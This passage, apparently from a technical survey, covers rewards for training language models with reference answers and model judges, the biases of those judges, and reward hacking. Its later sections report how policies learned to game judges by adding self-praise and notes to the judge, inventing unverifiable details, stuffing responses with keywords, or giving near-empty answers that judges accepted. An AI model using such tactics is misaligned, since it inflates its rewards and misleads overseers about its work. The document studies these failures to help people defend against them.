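| None, imitating the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 | – |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 | 0.7% |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 6.4% |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 6.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 | 8.3% |
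| Keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 0.7% |

RLVRR did best on all three models. Preparing its checks and extra references cost only about 21 US dollars. GPT-4.1 mini graded most of the benchmarks and may have favoured policies that learned GPT-4o mini's style. Such a bias can't explain the results on IFEval, because a program grades that benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.8 on IFEval with RLVRR, 43.9 with the rubric judge and 43.2 with the scalar reward model.

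BLEU did much worse here than in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and worse than imitation. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, while Chang and colleagues chose the hardest ones. When Chang and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 prompts, BLEU brought Qwen2.5-7B to 45.3 with the hardest prompts and 40.7 with random ones.

Small changes to the keyword formula can ruin it. When the reward was the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. The policy had learned to write very long responses that included as many keywords as possible. Even the better formula can't recognise negation. "The pan handle is well clear of the stove, and the knife is nowhere near the low table" contains all four keywords in order and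 would earn the full content reward.

### Rubrics written from references

A rubric keeps the judge but changes its task. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model read each question and its reference answer and write a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge marks each one as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

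r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is the mark and wⱼ the weight: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In another version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score from 1 to 10.

One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 mEq, but a doctor should start with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A response that recommends the full 780 mEq would fail the criteria for the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning about overcorrection, but could meet all the others. Its reward would then be 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, despite the dangerous recommendation.

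Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubrics against a judge that compares whole answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and measured the trained model's score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The judge gave one overall score in every version.

| What the judge used | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Neither a reference nor a rubric | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
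| A rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge the reference added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench probably favours the rubrics somewhat, because it grades responses with doctor-written rubrics. A rubric written without the reference scored only 0.3 points higher than direct comparison with the reference, so the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method is significantly better isn't convincing.

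*ARES* (2026) reports a different result from a similar comparison. The judge that compared responses with the reference produced the best policy on HealthBench, at 50.13, but the worst average across all benchmarks. The average was 52.69 with rubrics written for each question, 51.79 with one general rubric, and 49.53 with a judge without a rubric or reference. Direct comparison may work best when a benchmark rewards covering the same content as a standard answer.

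Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, explain mathematically when a checklist should beat a single pass-or-fail verdict. Averaging many small judgments cancels out some of the judge's random errors, but partial credit rewards incomplete responses. If the goal is to meet every criterion and the response fails at least one, the checklist is sure to give an update at least as accurate when

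m² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

Here K is the number of criteria, m is the average score that the checklist gives the response, and f is how often a single verdict wrongly accepts a failing response. The proof assumes that the judge's errors on different criteria are independent.

Suppose there are ten criteria and the judge is right about each 95% of the time. For a response that meets two of them, m is 0.23, so the checklist is sure to help if single verdicts accept at least 8% of failing responses. For a response that meets nine, m is 0.86 and the threshold is about 76%. So partial credit becomes more of a problem as the policy improves and most of its failures become near misses.

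The criteria also have to be good. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports better policies when a model repeatedly split broad criteria into narrower ones. Some tasks have no reference answer to write criteria from. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) covers one such task, virtual try-on, in which a model generates an image of a person wearing a chosen garment. A judge that listed the errors in each image led to better results than a rubric did and needed half as many judge calls.

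### Sending each criterion to a program or a judge

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions has worked better than using either alone. Many questions about images have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a system, RLR³, that uses both kinds of reward within a single question.

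If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a number or an object's position, a language model extracts the value given in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. For other criteria, a judge model compares the response with a short written reference and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model is shown the image, because a judge that can work out the answer from the image may credit the response with an answer the response never gave.

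RLR³ also limits partial credit. A response gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under this rule, the response recommending 780 mEq would get 0 instead of 0.51.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and tested it on 15 visual benchmarks. It averaged 73.5 before training, between 76.4 and 77.4 with an ordinary verifiable reward, and between 77.7 and 78.2 with RLR³. RLR³ beat the ordinary reward by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on the three datasets. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the scores after training are probably all a little too high.

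They also tested the grading on 1,000 ordinary responses and 250 of each kind of deliberately bad response. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary responses and how often the system wrongly credited three kinds of bad ones.

| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary responses | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, plausible but wrong | Wrong credit, written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
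| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The settings are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard test would not have revealed the difference. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but RLR³ made the fewest errors on all three kinds of bad response. Hiding the image makes sense here because the criteria already contain the facts the judge needs. Hiding it would not help the judge catch a caption that adds an invented cat, since no criterion is likely to mention one.

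### Comparing the methods

*Rubrics as Rewards* and *ARES* compare rubrics with a judge given the whole reference, and in both, rubrics written for each question did better on average. Jiang and colleagues found that keywords and style checks can beat a rubric judge, but they did not test a whole-answer judge. So developers can often do without a whole-answer judge. However, it needs little preparation and can catch a contradiction or serious mistake that a list of criteria omits. Judges also tend to become more lenient as the number of rules on a list grows.

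| Reward | What it needs | Cost during training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge comparing whole answers | A reference and a capable judge | At least one judge call per response | Good answers that differ from the reference |
| Word overlap | References of suitable length and style | Almost none | Paraphrase and negation |
| Embedding similarity | A reference and a small embedding model | One run of the small model per response | Negation and small factual errors |
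| Probability of the reference | A short reference | One extra pass through the policy | Errors in the final answer |
| Keywords and style checks | A reference, and a language model to prepare the checks | Almost none | Negation, synonyms and a different order |
| Rubric written from the reference | A reference, a model to write criteria, and a judge | At least one judge call per response | Anything not on the list, and serious errors hidden by partial credit |
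| RLR³ | A rubric, checking programs and a trained judge | One judge call per response, plus the programs | Invented details that no criterion covers |

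## Known errors of model judges

Model judges sometimes favour a response for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as its position in the prompt, its length or the model that wrote it. Zheng and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these errors in their 2023 work on LLM-as-a-judge. Researchers have since measured them in newer judges and found others, such as sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

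Some of a model judge's error is random and varies between runs, so averaging several runs reduces it. The rest is bias, which pushes verdicts in the same direction every time. Averaging more runs of the same judge doesn't remove its bias, and other judges may share it.

### Order of presentation

Researchers test for order effects by showing the judge each pair of responses twice and swapping the order the second time. Each response appears once in each position, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far 21 judges departed from 50% on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, so one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen. The researchers switched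 off the reasoning that some of these models normally do before they answer, so the results may not hold for ordinary use.

Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. After the swap, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set where one response is objectively correct.

Older open models do much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and 55.4% of pairs had a different winner after the two responses were swapped. The order must have changed some of the verdicts, because random error alone can't produce a figure above 50%. If a judge prefers response A with probability p in either order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

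The direction of position bias also varies. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model favoured the second position on all three tasks, while another favoured different positions on different tasks. A fixed correction would therefore not work for every judge.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls and counts some pairs as ties even though one answer is better. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, more than half of the pairs would become ties.

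Scoring each response separately against a reference answer avoids position bias, because there is no second candidate. The bias returns when the reference is one of two candidates being compared. If the reference always comes first and the judge favours the first candidate, responses will lose some close comparisons they should have won.

### Length

Norman and colleagues also measured the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023, at least with their prompt.

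These correlations are surprisingly low. Better responses are often longer, and in Chang and colleagues' data people preferred the longer one 65.1% of the time. Even an unbiased judge's scores should show some correlation with length, so this measure may miss part of the effect. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on model judges still lists a preference for longer answers among their biases. A more direct test would add sentences with no new information to a response and check whether its score rises. If it does, the developer can instruct the judge to ignore length, or can subtract a length penalty from the reward.

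A reference can reduce length bias by showing the judge how much detail the question needs, particularly if the prompt tells the judge to mark down extra detail. But it can introduce a new length bias. If the reference is long and the judge checks for every detail in it, short responses will lose reward even when they answer the question.

### Preference for related models

A judge may often pick responses from its own model family because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges picked the same family's responses. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average with the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. Each family's responses came from a model of a different size than the family's judge, so no judge graded its own responses.

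Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading here. That comparison puts Qwen's bias at 16.0 points and Yi's at −0.4, mainly because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They assigned about twice the probability per token to this text as to other text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but it fits earlier findings that models favour text that is more predictable to them.

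Other results on self-preference are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a third favoured its own family 2.8 points less than the other judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant self-preference for any of three families. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which covers legal writing, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers 0.62 points higher than the other judges did, but it also gave its top score to 19 of the 23 models, so it was probably just lenient.

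The evidence that judges favour their own answers is stronger for medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and hiding the models' names reduced it by only about 8%.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested the effect of references directly. Twelve multimodal models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored one another's captions, with and without human-written references. The researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions. In the table, 0 means no preference for a judge's own captions, and higher numbers mean a stronger preference.

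| Judge | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

All 12 models favoured their own captions in both settings. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there.

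References weakened the preference in some judges and apparently strengthened it in others. The increases are hard to interpret because the measure depends on how much the judges' scores vary. If references made the other judges agree more closely, the same preference would look larger. The results still show that providing a reference does not reliably reduce the preference.

In reinforcement learning, this bias may matter less than its size suggests. All the responses in a group come from the same policy, so if the judge adds the same bonus to each, their advantages don't change. The bias matters when the judge compares the policy's response with a reference from another model, or when it gives higher scores to whichever of the policy's responses are most predictable to it. Using a judge from a different model family should reduce the problem. Avoiding references written by the judge should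 also help, because Krumdick and colleagues found that such references made judges more lenient towards their own responses.

### Wording and format

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Each model judged ten pairs of responses 20 times with each prompt. In 25% of cases, the change in wording changed which response won the most votes. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the responses were similar in quality and the votes could be close.

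The wording and order of a rubric's criteria also affect a judge's results. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), paraphrasing the criteria or reversing their order changed the results most for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. A method that first turned the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusted the distribution of scores afterwards was more stable.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. The rubric's wording may influence the verdicts, but the model could also have learned which criteria are harder to satisfy.

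*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* reports that changing the score format raised or lowered ratings overall but left the order of the texts much the same. Such a shift would matter mainly if a fixed pass mark decided which responses earned a reward. Endorsements were more troubling, because telling the judge that readers liked a text made every model more likely to choose it on every task.

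Changing a judge's model can alter its verdicts far more than rewording its prompt. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool's AI tools for teachers and students. When a vendor upgraded one judge's model, the share of responses passing its factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the quality of the responses had not changed. Developers should therefore freeze both the prompt and the model version before training, and test a few paraphrases of the prompt on labelled responses.

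Model judges remain sensitive to the prompt even when they have a reference answer, because they need instructions for using it. Shi and colleagues' results with references also depended on the prompt.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

Yagubyan also had the two models judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts disagreed with its own majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of difficult pairs caused most of the disagreement. The order of the responses also varied between runs, which may account for some of it.

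When the same judges scored the responses separately on a scale of 1 to 10, the average gap between the two responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A forced choice can produce a winner even when the judge scores both responses almost equally.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely token at each step, reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Norman and colleagues used this setting, and their judges were highly consistent from run to run. However, consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest order bias.

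Repeating the judgment reduces random error. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) found that combining repeated scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points at five times the cost. Adding task-specific criteria raised it by 3.0 points at almost no extra cost, so a developer should probably try that first.

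A reference probably reduces random error as well, because the judge has less to work out. Shi and colleagues' judges agreed with one another more often when they had a reference, but agreement between different judges is only indirect evidence that one judge would be more consistent across repeated runs.

### Many rules in one prompt

A judge's verdict on one rule can also depend on which other rules are in the prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests in which judges checked a rule alone and then as part of a larger set. In one example, a response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when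 it checked 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec at once, including that one.

GPT-OSS-120B also gave inconsistent verdicts on a response that urged someone who felt "buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. It found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but with all 57 rules in the prompt, it decided that the response was encouraging safe behaviour.

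In almost all of the inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient when it had the full set of rules. Inconsistencies became more common as the number of rules grew, for every model tested. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but training the judge and making the rules clearer did.

An inconsistency shows that one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. Many rules are ambiguous even on their own. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* reports that, for 20 of 56 rules, judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. A judge that checks a rule in isolation may therefore sometimes be too strict, although that seems unlikely in the driving example.

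This matters for training mainly because adding criteria to a prompt can weaken the ones already there. The effect would probably be small in the kitchen example, which had only three criteria. With a long rubric, a developer should use separate calls to check the most important criteria, such as whether a medical response recommends a safe dose. Google's guidance also recommends giving each judge a single criterion.

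Separate checks can make the grading too strict. If each of 57 checks wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 44% of flawless responses will get at least one false report. A developer could let only the essential criteria reject a response outright, as in RLR³.

A reference answer doesn't solve this problem. It shows what a good response contains, but it can't show everything that a response must avoid.

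### Scores for responses about images

A vision-language model may rank answers about images sensibly but score them unreliably. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues tested this in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (April 2026) with LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model saw an image, a question and an answer, without a reference answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 5. The 5,717 answers covered 14 tasks and came from the benchmark introduced in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each answer also had a score from one person.

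The researchers used conformal prediction, a method that turns a single score into a range. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Use half of the answers for calibration, and predict each human score from the probabilities the judge gives to the scores 1 to 5.
2. Measure how far each prediction is from the human score, and find the distance q that covers 90% of the cases.
3. For a new answer with predicted score ŷ, report the range from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

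About 90% of these ranges should contain the human score. The researchers mainly used a more flexible version in which the range's width varies between answers. The table shows results for LLaVA-Critic on five of the tasks. The full scale is 4 points wide, so a width near 4 means the judge's score gives almost no information about the human score.

| Task | Width of the range | Correlation with human scores |
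|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality (AesBench) | 2.08 | 0.402 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 0.362 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 0.507 |
| Mathematics with figures (MathVista) | 3.37 | 0.376 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 0.411 |

Charts had the highest correlation of all 14 tasks, but also one of the wider ranges. A judge can order responses correctly even if its scores are wrong. For responses that people had scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, LLaVA-Critic's average scores were 2.73, 3.21, 3.79, 4.10 and 4.26. These averages are in the right order, but they are far too high for the worst responses and too low for the best. With a pass mark of 3, many responses that people had scored 2 would earn a reward.

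A judge that squeezes its scores towards the middle does little harm when training compares responses within a group, because dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads the scores out again. The division also enlarges any random errors in the scores.

The title overstates how well these judges rank. With a correlation of 0.507, they still put many responses in the wrong order. The correlation is also calculated across answers to different questions, whereas training compares answers to the same question. The earlier benchmark study provides some evidence that judges can rank, since its best judge, GPT-4V, agreed with people on 77.3% of pairs when ties were excluded.

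Part of the uncertainty comes from the human scores. On Polaris, a set of image captions with scores averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic's range was only 0.68 wide and its correlation was 0.906. Averaging the scores explains only some of this improvement, because captioning is also a single, well-defined task.

A reference would probably help most with charts, infographics and mathematics. These tasks had some of the widest ranges, and a known value or result can give the judge much of what it would otherwise have to work out from the image.

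### When correct responses are rare

A judge with a low error rate can still give many of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to hard questions and 100 are right. The judge passes 90 of the right responses and 45 (5%) of the 900 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, but a third of the 135 responses it rewards are wrong.

In general, the share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

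(1 − b) × f / [b × t + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of responses that are right, t is the share of right responses that pass, and f is the share of wrong responses that pass. If half of the 1,000 responses were right, the same judge would give only about 5% of its rewards to wrong answers. The problem is therefore worst on hard questions and early in training.

False positives can also affect training on questions that the policy never answers correctly. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 34%. When exactly one passes, its advantage is 2.65, so the update strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

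AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes judges that approve almost everything, including wrong outputs. Their accuracy looks high on datasets with few errors, because nearly every approval is correct. On hard questions, where most responses are wrong, most of their approvals would be mistakes.

A correct reference reduces f. In the earlier test of 624 answers, for example, judging by the reference led to only five wrong acceptances. But a wrong reference can raise f.

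MagicSchool had the same base-rate problem in reverse. Its judges looked for rare failures, such as unsafe content or false claims, and nearly all of their warnings were false. On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, 21 judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes:

- A judge raised a flag only if up to five repeated runs all found a failure. The system stopped at the first pass, which kept the cost down.
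- They chose the model for each judge separately, because some models were better at judging tone and others at checking structure or mathematics.
- They softened the rubrics. Depending on the judge, a failure had to be unambiguous, affect most of the response or be evident from the response as a whole.

After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (49% precision). They also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set. Some of the gain may not carry over to new cases, because the team used the same benchmark to choose the settings. The audits before and after the changes used different methods, and the results don't show how much each change contributed or how many moderate failures the judges now miss.

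Five other judges, which had to check long sets of instructions, remained too unreliable to use. They flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the benchmark, compared with a median of 0.04% for the 21 that MagicSchool deployed. Rohlfs and colleagues now think building a separate judge for each important instruction would be better.

### Averages and panels

Running the judge repeatedly helps only with errors that differ between runs. Suppose the judge in the example of 1,000 responses must pass a response twice before it earns a reward. If the errors are independent, about two wrong answers pass instead of 45, and 81 right answers pass instead of 90. If the judge makes the same mistakes both times, all 45 wrong answers still pass.

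A panel of different models may seem to solve this, but their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

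A panel of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If each judge had kept its own error pattern but erred independently of the others, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. People disagree about some of these sentence pairs, so the judges' "errors" may include defensible readings, but a comparison task with clearer answers gave a similar result.

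*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded scores. For images, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues found that combining the score probabilities of all three judges gave wider ranges than using Gemini alone (3.14 points compared with 2.85).

Panels are more useful when the bias differs between judges. In the captioning experiment, each judge favoured its own output, so the preferences partly cancelled out. A weighted average of five judges had a preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, and agreed with human scores about as well as GPT-4o did.

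The voting rule should depend on which error does more harm. MagicSchool reported a failure only if every run found one, because false warnings wasted its analysts' time. AICET recommends treating an output as suspect if even a few judges object, and found that this worked much better than a majority vote. AICET's rule usually suits training better, because accepting wrong answers tends to do more harm there than rejecting right ones.

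When all the judges make the same mistake, a correct reference answer can fix it by giving them information they don't have, but no voting rule can. A wrong reference can add a new mistake that they all share.

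## How a model in training learns to exploit the judge

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the grading, without doing the task better. A judge may make a particular mistake so rarely that no test reveals it. In training, however, the policy writes tens of thousands of responses, and each update makes it more likely to repeat whatever the judge scored too highly.

### How a rare error becomes common

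A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of response that triggers it and the judge then rewards that response. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

The expected number of undeserved rewards in a training step is Npf, where N is the number of responses, p is the share that follow a particular bad pattern, and f is the probability that the judge accepts such a response. If a step has 256 responses, 2% follow the pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy gets about three undeserved rewards. The update makes the pattern more common, so the next step produces more undeserved rewards.

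The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven different judges and tracked 14 patterns of response that contain no real work. The original model produced only 19 such responses in 174,760 attempts, and in the control runs it exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model before the main runs to produce each pattern between 0.3% and 4% of the time. At least one pattern spread in 12 of the main runs. The first to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. A developer who tested only the judge would therefore have predicted the wrong pattern in half of these runs.

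These patterns took hold after the judge had rewarded them 234 to 804 times. At three rewards per step, that would take about 80 to 270 steps, or fewer if the pattern is rewarded more often as it spreads. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was trained from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three.

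All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Few responses to such problems earn a reward, so each one that does gets a large advantage. Early in training, an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The experiment used one small policy and artificially raised the starting rates, so its results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often exploitation happens in practice.

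Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the reward exploitable by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They recorded the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight settings, the policy, Qwen3-4B, began to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The training reward then kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began earliest for features that already tended to appear in good responses, probably because ordinary training was already making them more common.

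A bonus for self-praise could greatly reduce the policy's performance. On HealthBench, its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without the bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with it.

### Self-praise and invented details in answers about images

The policy can also start praising itself when nobody has added a bonus for it. *Vero*, from April 2026, describes an open method for training models to reason about images. The training data has 600,000 examples in six equal categories, including charts, science, counting and captioning. Programs grade most of the answers. For open-ended ones, the judge is Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, which scores each response from 1 to 10 and compares it with a reference answer if there is one. If s is this score, the reward is

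0.8 × (s − 1) / 9 + 0.2 × format

where format is 1 for a correctly laid-out response. A penalty applies to responses close to the length limit. The policy samples eight responses to each question.

The researchers included open-ended tasks because leaving them out had damaged the model. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on three tests of captioning and instruction-following.

| Training | Score |
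|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| The five other categories | 26.8 |
| The five other categories, with guidance in the system prompt and a set format for final answers | 47.7 |
| All six categories, with judge rewards for open-ended tasks | 70.6 |

After training on the five other categories, the model gave terse answers to everything, even when asked for a description. Guidance and formatting recovered about half of the lost score. Adding open-ended tasks recovered the rest and raised the score above its original level, and the model kept its gains in the other categories.

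The gain from the last step can't be attributed entirely to the judge, because a program also graded some of the added tasks. Of the six datasets in the new category, four used the judge alone, one used rules alone, and one used both equally. But the reward clearly mattered as well as the data, since training on all six categories with a checker designed for mathematical answers gave a score of only 34.3.

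In early runs with the judge, the policy started to add remarks praising its own responses, such as that a description was exhaustive or that the response met every requirement. It also added details that nobody could reliably read from a screenshot, such as a "15px vertical gap between username and password fields", exact colour codes and font sizes. These details made a response look thorough, and the text-only judge could not check them.

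Even a small preference for such additions could be enough to spread them, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in score.

The researchers responded by adding "automatic failure conditions" to the judge's prompt. A response must get a score of 1, whatever its other merits, if it contains either of the following:

- notes to the judge, or comments about how the policy wrote the answer
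- claims about the answer's own correctness, completeness or quality, or about how well it follows instructions

The judge must check for both explicitly and can't give partial credit. A score of 1 makes the judge's part of the reward 0, so a self-praising response can get a total reward of at most 0.2. If one response in a group of eight scores 1 for self-praise and the other seven score 8, its advantage is −2.65, so training discourages self-praise instead of reinforcing it.

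The researchers say these strict instructions were enough to stop the reward hacking. They don't report how often the policy praised itself before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. Qwen3-32B also judged the evaluations that needed a text-only judge, so any remaining preference the policy had exploited could have raised its test scores too.

The failure conditions also cover self-praise better than invented details. They apply to notes to the judge and claims about quality, and a pixel measurement is neither. The prompt tells the judge to lower the score for padding, but the judge first has to recognise the measurement as padding. A separate check for attribute relevance would help, since the exact gap between two fields rarely matters to the person asking, but it would not catch invented details that were relevant.

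### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't prevent exploitation, even when the task has a correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even though its prompt included the question and the reference answer.

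The researchers then tested judges with ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
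| Ma and colleagues' small judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Su and colleagues' small judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 versus 0.90). Normal responses nearly always attempt the question, so the test had no examples of what the policy would later write.

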